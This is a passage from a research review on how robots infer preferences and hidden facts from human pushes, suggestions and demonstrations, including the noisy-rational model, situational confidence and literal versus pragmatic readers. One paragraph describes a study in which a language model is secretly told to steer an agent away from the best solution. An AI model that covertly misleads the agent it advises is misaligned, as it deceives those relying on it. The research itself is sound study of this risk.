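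| Eight rocks, 1 | 21.6 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 23.6 |
| Eight rocks, 2 | 21.6 | 21.1 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| Eight rocks, 5 | 21.6 | 27.6 | 27.9 | 27.8 |
| Four rocks, 1 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Four rocks, 2 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Four rocks, 5 | 10.2 | 16.3 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

Following the suggestions blindly does worse than ignoring them in four of the nine cases, including all three with β at 1. A machine that updates its beliefs from the suggestions can also do worse. With eight rocks and a poor suggester, the machine that assumes β is 5 scores 15.0, compared with 21.6 for ignoring the suggestions. The machine that learns β beats the unaided one in every row and does about as well as a machine given the right value.

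Reliability can change, for example when an operator gets tired, so Asmar and Kochenderfer tested a version that allows a 5% chance at each step that β has changed. After the suggester got worse, this version recovered faster than one that assumed a constant β. But without new suggestions, its belief about β drifts most of the way back to even odds in about 33 steps, roughly the length of one game of Tag.

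They also let the machine decide when to ask for a suggestion. In Tag, asking uses up a turn while the opponent keeps moving. A machine that wrongly assumed β was 5 asked a purely random suggester for advice about 22 times a game and scored −15.0, against −10.8 for one that never asked. The machine that learned β soon stopped asking the same suggester. It asked once every three games on average and scored −11.3, so it lost half a point finding out that the advice was worthless. With a suggester whose β was 5, it asked about three times a game and scored −7.4.

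In RockSample, where each question carried a 1-point penalty, the learning machine never asked, even when the suggester was excellent. A machine that assumed β was 5 did ask, and with the best suggester it scored 11.8 points instead of 10.2. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe not asking as a rational response to the penalty. But if a machine gets advice only by asking, and its initial estimate of the adviser's reliability is too low for it to ask, it will never learn that the adviser is good.

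The noisy model doesn't have to be exactly right. In one test the suggester was crude: it pointed towards a wall of the grid only when the opponent, but not the machine, was within two squares of that wall. The learning machines still scored about −7.4, well above the unaided machine's score.

### False facts that explain a real preference

All of this depends on the suggester and the machine sharing goals. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022) warn that a malicious suggester would push the machine's belief towards whatever states could explain the bad advice. An ordinary difference in taste between the two has the same effect.

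Suppose the floor in the corridor is dry, and the woman dislikes having the robot near her desk. The robot makes three trips in one morning, and she steers it onto B every time. If the robot uses the noisy model with β at 1 and assumes that she shares its goals, its probability for a wet floor rises from 0.10 to 0.48, 0.89 and then 0.98, even though the floor is dry. After the same three trips, a robot that also allowed for a dislike would assign a probability of 0.54 to a wet floor and 0.51 to a dislike.

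Looking at the floor helps the second robot far more than the first. Suppose each has a camera that tells wet from dry correctly 95% of the time, and the camera reports a dry floor. The robot that allows for a dislike lowers its probability of a wet floor to 0.06 and raises its probability of a dislike to 0.93. The robot that assumes shared goals still gives a wet floor a probability of 0.78. It has no other good explanation for three pushes, so it concludes that the camera is probably wrong.

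If the robot also learned how reliable she is, it would make a different mistake. Suppose it knows from its own sensors that the floor is dry on all three trips, and it starts with β equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. After she pushes it three times onto route B, which it considers worse, it is 99% sure that β is 0, meaning that she pushes at random. The next day route A has a puddle that the robot can't see, and she pushes it onto B again. Its probability for a wet floor rises only from 0.100 to 0.102, so it still prefers A. Because the robot couldn't represent her dislike, it attributed her earlier pushes to chance, and it now learns almost nothing about the floor from her pushes.

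The lowest reliability score that Asmar and Kochenderfer allow represents random advice, so the score also can't represent an adviser who knows the right answer and avoids it. *Under the Influence* (2026) sets up that situation for agents built on language models, in tasks such as finding a download on the web or merging code. A second model, given the best solution in advance, sends the agent suggestions. It is told either to recommend the best choice or to steer the agent away from it, and the agent can't see these instructions.

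Sometimes the person shares the machine's goals, but the machine's model lacks the fact that would explain the advice. The pilot can infer high ground only because the pilot already considers it a possibility. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) deals with agents that lack some of the relevant variables. An expert who sees such an agent act badly may tell it, for example, to take an umbrella instead of a sun hat when it is raining. The agent can follow the advice in situations that look the same to it, whatever its past data suggest. If this leads to a misunderstanding, the conflict exposes a gap in the agent's model that it can't fill by reweighting the states it already knows, but it can ask the expert a question whose answer does fill the gap.

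### How people handle the same inference

People also have to decide whether someone's choice reflects information or taste. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2023), in *Heterogeneous Tastes and Social (Mis)Learning*, tested how well they do this in two online experiments with 455 participants. Each participant chose between a cash bonus of $30, $40 or $50 and a gift card for a particular business, such as Starbucks or PetSmart. The card was equally likely to hold $20 or $100, and the participant got a private hint about the amount. The hint was right three times out of four. Later, participants saw other people's choices and estimated how likely each person was to have received a good hint.

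A refusal may mean that the hint was bad or that the person doesn't care for the business. About half of the time people took the cash whatever the hint, so a refusal doesn't prove that the hint was bad. With a $40 bonus, a fully informed observer would have put the chance of a good hint after a refusal at 35% on average. Participants put it at 32%, so they read slightly too much into refusals. They made a larger error when somebody accepted a card, reading too little into it and putting the chance of a good hint at 78% when it should have been 97%.

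Participants' own tastes affected their estimates. When they would have followed the hint themselves, they put the chance of a good hint after a refusal about 2.6 percentage points lower than when they would have taken the cash regardless. The gap shrank to 1.8 points after Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong allowed for differences between businesses. This is a mild form of the shared-goal assumption, and a machine with no other explanation for a refusal would make a far larger error. In the second experiment, participants also saw how the other person had rated the business, and their estimates were no better overall.

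Small errors of this kind can grow when people learn from one another. *Taste Projection in Models of Social Learning* (Gagnon-Bartsch, 2016) gives a theoretical example in which 75% of investors want the safer of two assets and the rest want a higher return. The investors know which taste is more common but overestimate how common it is. Once they believe that asset A is safe, 75% of them buy it. They expected more to do so, so they conclude that the others must have private information in favour of B, and the majority moves to B. Fewer investors then buy B than expected, so the majority moves back to A, and the market never settles. If each investor instead believes that their own taste is the most common, they all end up buying the same asset, each certain that it suits them.

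*Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) models people who each get one private signal about the world at the start and afterwards learn only by watching what others do. It proves that, for any state of the world, even an arbitrarily slight misjudgement of other people's tastes can leave everyone certain of that state, whatever the truth. Over time, people's behaviour comes to depend almost entirely on what they believe rather than on the world itself, and the group's belief settles where the behaviour people expect matches the behaviour they see.

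The result is less severe when there are only a few possible states, because a small enough misjudgement then does no harm. A lone observer who keeps receiving new signals about the world and misreads them only slightly also ends up approximately right. A robot that keeps checking the corridor floor is like this observer. A fleet of robots that learn about the floor mainly from one another's detours would be much less protected against small misjudgements.

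## Reading the action as evidence of preferences

Methods for teaching a robot by touch usually assume that the person and the robot see the same world, so the robot can learn from a push only what the person wants. Designers of robot arms did not always treat pushes as information. A typical arm gave way while someone held it and went back to its planned path when they let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argued that a push is useful evidence of how the robot should do its task. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) described the method at greater length.

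### From a push to a change of weights

In the running example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The robot scores each path by its features, which are properties it can measure, such as the length of the path or the height of the cup above the table. The preference parameter θ, which only the person knows, is a list of weights, one for each feature. The value of a path ξ is θ · Φ(ξ), which is the total of each feature along the path, multiplied by its weight and then summed over all the features.

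A push changes the robot's estimate of the weights, θ̂, in four steps:

1. The robot plans the path ξ_r that scores best under θ̂ and sets off along it.
2. The person pushes, and the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push: ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h. Here U_h is the push, μ sets how far the path bends, and A spreads the bend smoothly over the neighbouring points. The robot treats ξ_h as the path the person would have preferred.
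3. The robot compares the features of the two paths and moves its weights towards the corrected one: new θ̂ = θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)), where α is the size of the step.
4. It plans the best path under the new weights and follows that path after the person lets go.

Suppose the robot at first cares only about keeping its path short, and the person pushes the arm down because she wants the cup nearer the table. With α at 1, the weights might change like this:

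| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.50 | 0.55 | −1.00 | −0.95 |
| Height above table | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Closeness to laptop | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |

The rule in the third step comes from noisy-rational choice, with some approximations to make it fast enough for a moving arm. After the first push, the most probable weights are those that maximize θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / 2α. The first term is larger for weights that give the corrected path a much higher score than the planned one. The second term penalizes weights far from the old estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule.

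In one approximation, the robot keeps only its best estimate of θ, without a probability for each possible value. Losey and colleagues tested their approximations in a simple simulation with a person who behaved as the model assumes. The robot that kept only its best estimate had a normalized loss of 0.62 compared with ideal behaviour, against 0.55 for a robot that kept the probabilities.

The last row of the table shows something the robot learned by mistake. The downward push also brought the cup closer to the laptop, so the robot now slightly prefers being near laptops. To reduce such mistakes, Losey and colleagues also tried changing only the weight of the feature that changed most, which here is height. They simulated a person who kept accidentally pulling the arm towards her body. She had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it learned from every feature, and 3.56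 when it learned from one at a time.

Learning weights also lets the robot apply a correction elsewhere. In another simulation, a person wanted the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop. After four corrections, the robot avoided the laptop by itself. A robot that only bent its path, without changing its weights, needed more corrections and more effort from the person. In a study with a real robot arm, people spent less time and effort on a robot that learned from their pushes than on one that went back to its old path. Losey and colleagues chose the correct behaviour in that study and showed it to the participants first, so the study tested how well people can teach a preference, not whether the robot can infer why they pushed.

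In 2020, Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan described the general form of this inference in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat any feedback as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some robot behaviour. For a push, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and each stands for the path it would produce. For a demonstration, the options are the paths themselves, and for an off switch, they are to let the robot continue or to stop it. In every case, the person makes a noisy-rational choice, valuing each option by the expected reward of the behaviour it stands for. The robot can therefore combine demonstrations, comparisons and corrections in one estimate of θ. But if the reward is the only unknown in the model, anything the person saw and the robot missed will distort that estimate.

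### How a wet floor becomes a lasting preference

Losey and colleagues say someone might push the robot arm because it is holding the cup at an angle that will spill the coffee, or because it is carrying the cup higher than the person likes. Their method stores both reasons as weights. That works for the spill because the robot can measure the cup's angle and only needs to learn that the angle matters.

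The rule does not work for a fact the robot can't measure. Suppose the coffee robot rolls along the corridor close to the woman's desk and can't see a wet patch on the floor beside the desk. She pushes the robot towards the opposite wall. The robot can measure the length of its path and how close it comes to desks. If the push lowers its closeness to desks from 0.7 to 0.3, then with α at 1 the weight on closeness falls from 0 to −0.4. The rule can only record the push as a dislike, whereas the earlier calculation for the corridor divided the probability between a dislike and a wet floor.

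The floor may be dry by noon, but the weight stays at −0.4. Without a push, the planned and corrected paths are the same, so the rule doesn't change the weight. The robot will return to its old path only if someone pushes it back towards a desk, and nobody has much reason to do that if the wider path is just a little slower. Losey and colleagues count it as an advantage that a robot corrected towards one table will also move closer to the next, but by the same mechanism, one puddle would keep the coffee robot away from every desk in the building.

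A similar error occurs when the robot lacks a feature that the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot's arm away from her body. The robot doesn't measure its distance from people, but it does measure its distance from the table, which the push also changes. It therefore learns to carry things closer to the table, which she never asked for. Keeping a probability for every possible θ would not prevent this, because none of them would account for distance from people.

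### Learning less from a push that nothing explains

The safeguard that Bobu and colleagues propose uses the person's effort as a clue. The easiest way for the woman to bring the cup closer to the table would have been to push it straight down, so if she pushed mostly sideways, she probably wanted something else. For each push, the robot therefore calculates the smallest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount and compares it with the actual push.

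Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the resulting estimate as

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*_H‖²)),

where u_H is the actual push, u*_H is the smallest push with the same effect on the feature, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight the person puts on effort. For example, take a flat world with two dimensions and λ at 1. A push of 5 units down and 1 sideways has a squared size of 26, and a push straight down would have needed 25, so β̂ is 1. A push of 5 down and 12 sideways has a squared size of 169, so β̂ is about 0.007.

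Bobu and colleagues use the β of noisy-rational choice, which they call situational confidence. They take a low β as a sign that the robot's features can't explain what the person did, whereas Asmar and Kochenderfer took it as a sign of an unreliable adviser.

The robot then turns β̂ into a probability, w, that its features do explain the push. It starts from even odds and compares β̂ with values from earlier recordings in which the researchers knew what each person was trying to correct. It also takes account of how much the features changed. The update becomes

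new θ̂ = θ̂ + α × w × (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)).

If w is 1, the robot learns as much as before. If w is 0, it leaves its weights alone.

For the recordings, 12 people each made single corrections to a robot arm carrying a cup, adjusting its distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup. The researchers then calculated β̂ with different features removed from the robot's list, so that the same push could count as explained or unexplained. β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (p = 0.0017) and close to zero for most unexplained ones. The unexplained pushes still changed features that were on the list, so a robot without the safeguard would have learned something false from them.

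In another study, 12 participants corrected a learning robot in four tasks. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each error, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The main measure was regret, the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the path participants were told to teach.

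The safeguard significantly lowered regret when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001) and made no significant difference when the robot had it (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the safeguard, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, since the safeguard only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing. Ten of the 12 participants had a technical background, and all were between 18 and 30, so the study is weak evidence about how other people push.

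The study also assumed that the robot knew where all the objects and the person were, because sensing was not its subject. It therefore tested the safeguard only on missing preferences. Whether the safeguard also catches pushes made because of a hidden fact has to be inferred from how β̂ works.

### When high confidence is wrong

That inference doesn't prevent the mistake in the corridor. The wet patch is beside the desk, so pushing the robot straight away from the patch is also the easiest way to move it away from the desk. Her actual push is therefore the same as the smallest one, so β̂ is as high as it can be and the robot learns the false dislike in full. If she had to drag the robot backwards along the desk to keep it out of the water, β̂ would be low. Whether the safeguard works therefore depends on where the wet patch is.

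Bobu and colleagues found the same weakness with a missing preference, using complete demonstrations by 12 people. The robot could represent three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, a preference the robot could not represent, it correctly ended with low confidence in every candidate. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and one of these made the robot highly confident that the person was protecting the laptop.

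The demonstrations that kept away from the person but passed close to the laptop did not have this effect. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot still favoured the laptop explanation, but less confidently than when people really were protecting the laptop. Twelve people avoiding the same puddle beside the same desk would not provide this contrast, and would make the robot surer of its mistake.

Confidence can also be low when the robot has the right feature. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, in a smooth, natural movement. By the robot's measure, it was best to move the cup straight down to the table and keep it there. A single ordinary demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt at any particular goal, although the robot worked out the preference after seeing all 12 demonstrations.

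### What low confidence leaves open

A low β̂ has at least three possible causes. The person may want something that isn't on the robot's list, may have seen something the robot hasn't, or may have slipped. All three can produce a push that is an inefficient way of changing any known feature, so we can't tell from a low β̂ alone which one caused it.

If the robot's model is missing a preference, the robot needs a new feature. If the robot is missing a fact, it should look again at its surroundings, and if the person slipped, it can carry on. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with a person could stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low. If the robot is doing a task near a person who occasionally corrects it, they suggest it may be appropriate to dismiss corrections it can't explain and continue as planned.

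Dismissing the correction is dangerous if the person was acting on a fact. With unchanged weights, the robot makes the same plan as before, so it heads back towards the water as soon as the woman lets go. The robot that wrongly learned a dislike of desks would at least not have lost its coffee. A robot with low confidence should therefore decide separately what to do now and what to learn. For example, it could finish the trip along the corrected path without changing its weights. Losey and colleagues compared a robot of this kind with a learning robot in their laptop simulation. It did worse because the person had a stable preference, but failing to learn would be no drawback if the correction were about a puddle that dries by noon.

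### What the timing of a correction adds

So far the robot has used only the direction and force of the push, but when the person chooses to step in may also be informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this with data from 120 participants, 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections. Each participant supervised a robot arm as it placed blocks of various shapes into holes of the matching colour. Some of the robot's planned targets were slightly off or in holes of the wrong colour. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a fixed script.

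The researchers trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the robot's path and a possible goal. They used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the time of a correction. Someone who wants the block in the blue hole has little reason to interrupt an arm that is heading straight there, so an interruption at that moment is evidence against the blue hole. A second model used only where the person grasped the arm and which way they first moved it.

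Combining the two models located the intended goal better than either did alone, except when corrections from the last tenth of the path were included. The combination then did worse than position and direction alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually released it very close to the goal. Timing is therefore useful because it lets a robot start helping sooner, while the person is still moving the arm.

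*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* uses 876 corrections from the same data to separate what a robot can learn from before and after a person intervenes. It assumes only that the corrected movement was better than what the robot was about to do, and that the robot's behaviour was getting worse just before the person stepped in. Comparisons from after the intervention were the better guide to the person's goal, while those from before it better predicted when the next correction would come, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds against 1.2.

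But the timing also depends on what people expect of the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise either a competent arm, which would have succeeded in 75% of trials without help, or an incompetent one, which would have succeeded in 25%. When the arm would have succeeded, people corrected the competent one in 9.8% of trials and the incompetent one in 2.0%. When it would have failed, they failed to correct the incompetent one in 11.3% of trials and the competent one in 2.8%.

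The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They now suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt. If so, people will give a robot more needless pushes as it improves, and a robot that treats each push as evidence of a preference will learn from them.

### Interventions as demonstrations

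The update rule assumes that the corrected path is better than the planned one. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked how often that holds when people take control of a robot in training. Eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm in three tasks, for 24 training runs in total. The researchers had trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how many steps remained.

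They scored each action by the number of steps needed to finish after it, divided by the number needed after the best available action. The average was 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for demonstrations people had given separately, where the reference policy scores 1.00 by definition. In 30.1% of the stretches when a person had control, the robot ended up further from finishing than when the person took over. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. So even the modest assumption that a correction improves on what the robot was doing is often false for individual actions.

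Some of this is probably clumsiness, since participants steered the arm with a hand controller that allowed only a few kinds of movement and watched it through two camera views. Some of it may reflect different but workable strategies, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. People also tended to step in after the robot had made little progress for a while, when its latest action was often no worse than usual. A robot that considers only the moment before a correction may therefore miss what caused it.

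Neither the February timing study nor *Q-OIL* reports varying what the person could see, so their results can't show whether people step in earlier, or steer better, when they act on a fact the robot has missed. Such a correction could also score poorly on the robot's own measure. If a simulated arm had to go around an obstacle that the reference policy didn't account for, a sensible detour would count as lost progress.

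Teegavarapu and colleagues treat poor interventions as suggestions. Their method gives the robot a small bonus for doing what the person did, while a separate estimate, based only on whether the task succeeds, limits how far the bonus can spread. In their experiments this raised success rates by 10 to 50%. The robot can learn from advice that may be bad because it finds out whether it succeeded. In an assistance game the robot never observes the reward, so it can't check what it concludes from a push in this way.

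## Reading actions and words meant to teach

The methods so far treat a push as a way to get the robot onto a better path. But someone who knows the robot learns from her may also push to teach it, and may then push differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook making dinner works as efficiently as she safely can. If a beginner is watching, she makes sure the beginner sees her wash her hands thoroughly after touching the raw meat.

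### Showing and doing

Their simplest case is a grid three squares wide and two high. A person starts in the middle of the bottom row, and her goal is either X, in the top left corner, or Y, in the top right. She can reach X by the inside route (up, then left) or the outside route (left, then up). Both take two steps, so if she only wants to get to X, either will do.

The outside route is stronger evidence that someone wants X, because the inside route starts with a step up, which would also be a sensible start towards Y. Suppose someone who wants X takes each route 46% of the time, while someone who wants Y mistakenly takes the inside route to X 7% of the time and the outside route 1% of the time. If the two goals are equally likely at first, the probability that the person wants X rises to 87% after an observer sees the inside route and 98% after the outside route.

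A person who wants to show her goal should therefore prefer the outside route. Ho and colleagues model her choice as

P(path | goal) ∝ P(observer infers goal | path)^α,

where the observer assumes that she is just doing the task, and a larger α means she tries harder to be clear. In this example she takes the outside route 49% of the time with α at 1, and 92% of the time with α at 20.

The first experiment used a larger grid with three possible goals and 59 participants. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The "showing" group earned a bonus based on how well a partner did. The partner saw their moves but didn't know where the goal was. For the two goals where the model predicts a difference, the showing group took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 of every three trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. The showing group also swerved more on the way to the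 third goal, which the model did not predict.

In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost them two points per step, and only the demonstrator knew which. People doing the task went straight to the goal. People showing how to do it crossed several safe colours on the way and returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. They still won as many points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which doesn't account for teaching, learned the value of the tiles better from the paths meant to show the task than from the efficient ones.

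### Literal and pragmatic readers

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) explain the two ways of reading an action using the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement and is trying to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. The robot sees a person take the pavement. Suppose the pavement and the grass are equally quick routes, and the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to the grass being allowed.

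A literal reader assumes she was only trying to get where she was going. If grass is fine, she would still take the pavement half the time, so seeing her take it lowers the chance that grass is fine from 1/2 to 1/3. A pragmatic reader assumes she chose her path partly to inform. Somebody teaching that grass is fine would have walked on it, so the pragmatic reader concludes it is off limits. That is correct if she was teaching, and the literal reader has then learned less than it could. But if she was just walking, the pragmatic reader has inferred a ban from a choice she may have made at random.

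People expect listeners to use context to work out what they mean. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives". A pragmatic assistant can use the number of plates to work out how many to bring. The paper's assistant infers the person's goal from actions and words together, and it was more accurate and more helpful than one that took instructions literally. It does not treat its own actions as evidence about the person's goal, because it might then take its own inactivity as a sign that the person didn't need help. In these tests the person and the assistant see the same room, so the assistant never has to consider whether the person has seen something it missed.

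### What a literal reader cannot learn from one action

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac show that a literal reader can leave a person with no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. They have already built a stack of two, and each has one block left. The person wants either a low shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side of the stack, or a tall shape, which needs one on top and one at the side, in either order. Only she knows which. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

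| Person's block, robot's block | Payoff if she wants the low shape | Payoff if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Call the robot's prior probability for the low shape b. If she wants the low shape and gives no thought to what the robot will infer, she has only one good move, which is to place her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, both moves are equally good and she makes each half of the time. When she places her block at the side, Bayes' rule therefore gives

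P(low | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

The formula already assumes that she makes no mistakes, so a more careful person could not raise the literal robot above its limit, which is 1/3 when b is 0.2.

The robot should put its own block at the side only if the low shape is now more likely than the tall one, which requires 2b/(1 + b) to be greater than one half, and so b to be greater than one third. If b is smaller, nothing she does will get her the low shape. If she places her block at the side, the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and completes it by putting its block on top. If she places hers on top, the robot rules out the low shape and completes the tall one by putting its block at the side.

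The same limit applies with more goals. The literal robot keeps every goal for which the observed action would have been a best move, divides each goal's prior by its number of best moves, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If more than one goal remains, it can't be certain of any of them.

A pragmatic robot escapes the limit by assuming that the person thinks about how a literal robot would react. The literal robot she imagines is slightly noisy. With b at 0.2 and that robot's β at 1, it would follow her side block with another side block 34% of the time, and her top block with another top block 12% of the time. Her moves would then have these expected payoffs:

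| Her move | If she wants the low shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She should now place her block on top if she wants the tall shape, although either move would have worked for the task alone. A robot that expects her to reason like this takes a block on the side to mean the low shape and a block on top to mean the tall one. If she is reliable, the robot is certain of her goal after one move.

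Signalling doesn't lower the pair's score, because they can still earn the full 2 points after either move. Lazarski and Fisac prove that whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't lower the score, one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies. Their algorithm finds these policies about as quickly as a planner that already knows the goal could plan the task.

The escape depends on how careful she is. If she wants the tall shape, placing her block on top is only 0.44 points better, so a careless person will often fail to put it there. With b at 0.2, a pragmatic robot that sees a side block gives the low shape a probability of 0.31 if her β is 1, 0.71 if it is 5 and 0.95 if it is 10.

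### When nobody meant to teach

A robot may misjudge whether a person is teaching, and Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse. The block game gives an idea of the answer. Suppose that people want the low shape 20% of the time and that nobody slips. The average payoffs are:

| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Only doing the task | 1.6 | 1.2 |

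The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot always builds the right shape when the person is teaching. If she wants the tall shape and isn't teaching, it builds the wrong shape whenever she happens to place her block at the side.

Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in every game with a shared payoff. The pragmatic robot is the best partner for a teacher, so it does at least as well with her as the literal robot does. A teacher adjusts her behaviour to suit the literal robot, so the two do at least as well as they would if she weren't teaching. The literal robot is the best partner for someone who isn't teaching, so it does at least as well with that person as the pragmatic robot does. A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a non-teacher.

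Which robot is better on average depends on how many people teach, so this comparison of mistakes does not settle it. In the block game, the pragmatic robot does better when the share of teachers is above (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which is 50% when b is 0.2 and 98% when b is 0.01. The surer a robot is of the tall shape, the more evidence it needs that people are teaching before it should let a single block change its conclusion.

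Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues had collected. Each robot guessed which of eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours the person had in mind. As expected, the pragmatic robot did worst with people who were only doing the task. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better.

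Real teachers don't behave like the model. Of the people asked to teach, 70.0% fitted the teaching model better than the literal one, while 89.7% of those only doing the task fitted the literal model better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. People must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

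Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixture of the two models. The mixture predicted people's moves far better than either model alone, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They show how this can happen with a small example, in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, yet gives the true goals a lower probability (0.125 against 0.148). The better predictor is more accurate about an action that only one goal could produce, which reveals the goal under either model. The worse predictor is more accurate about the ambiguous action, where the robot's guess depends on the model.

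Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, however accurate its model of her is, and that this gives her more control. They are right about the low shape. Someone who wants it will place her block at the side whether or not she is teaching, and only the pragmatic robot will then build it. But people who want the tall shape are worse off with the pragmatic robot if they don't know to place their block on top. Someone who works with the robot every day could discover this after a few failures, whereas no amount of practice would get the literal robot to build the low shape.

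But their paper has no human participants, so it can't show that people do discover the signals, and a visitor who pushes an unfamiliar robot only once has no chance to discover them. The reply is a good reason to want a pragmatic robot for regular users, especially when the robot's first guess about their goals may be badly wrong. It does not rebut Milli and Dragan's finding that a pragmatic robot gained nothing with real people who were trying to teach.

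### Working out whether someone is teaching

A robot can also treat the person's way of teaching as another unknown. In Losey and O'Malley (2019), *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, a robot has to sort screws into short and long, and a person points to one short screw. The boundary between short and long is just above that screw's length if she deliberately chose the longest short screw, but it could be much higher if she chose a short screw at random. The robot keeps a joint belief over boundaries and teaching strategies, and updates it after each choice.

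In simulations, this robot made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed everyone used the same strategy, even when it started with the wrong idea of how common each strategy was. After a single choice, though, it did no better than a robot that assigned fixed odds to the two strategies, because it had not yet learned anything about the person. The same limit could apply to the woman in the corridor, who may push only once.

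The demonstrations themselves contain some clues about whether the demonstrator means to teach. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) models an observer who isn't sure whether a demonstrator is trying to inform. The model assigned a higher probability to teaching when the paths came from people who really were trying to show something.

Noticing how someone communicates is only useful if the machine acts on it. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) gave language models building instructions from two speakers who sometimes left out the number or colour of the blocks. The missing detail always matched the previous structure when Pragmatic Pia was speaking, but in only 4 of 12 incomplete instructions from Literal Lisa. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. Guessing from context therefore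 earned 10 points per incomplete instruction with Pia and lost 3.3 on average with Lisa, so a builder should have learned to guess with Pia and ask Lisa.

The models, all from 2025, reported less confidence in their guesses about Lisa's instructions, so their confidence reflected the difference. But they acted on it poorly, as some asked too many questions no matter who was speaking and others kept guessing.

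### Instructions and descriptions

Words let a teacher choose how general to be. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compare two kinds of message. An instruction names an action, such as picking the spotted red mushroom. A description gives the value of a feature, such as −2 for blue. They imagine a guide who advises a tourist at one mushroom patch, after which the tourist may visit others alone. The horizon, H, is the total number of patches. The guide values a message at

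(1/H) × reward at this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward at future patches.

When the horizon H is 1, the best message is an instruction, because it picks out the best mushroom in front of the tourist. But that mushroom may not be at the next patch, where a tourist who takes the instruction literally has to choose at random. A description still helps at the next patch, so descriptions become the better choice as the horizon grows. At long horizons the guide may even describe a feature that none of the mushrooms at the first patch has.

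Sumers and colleagues had 99 people act as guides for a tourist and choose 2,772 messages in total from menus. The guides mostly gave instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit, and descriptions when there were two or four. All but three guides used both.

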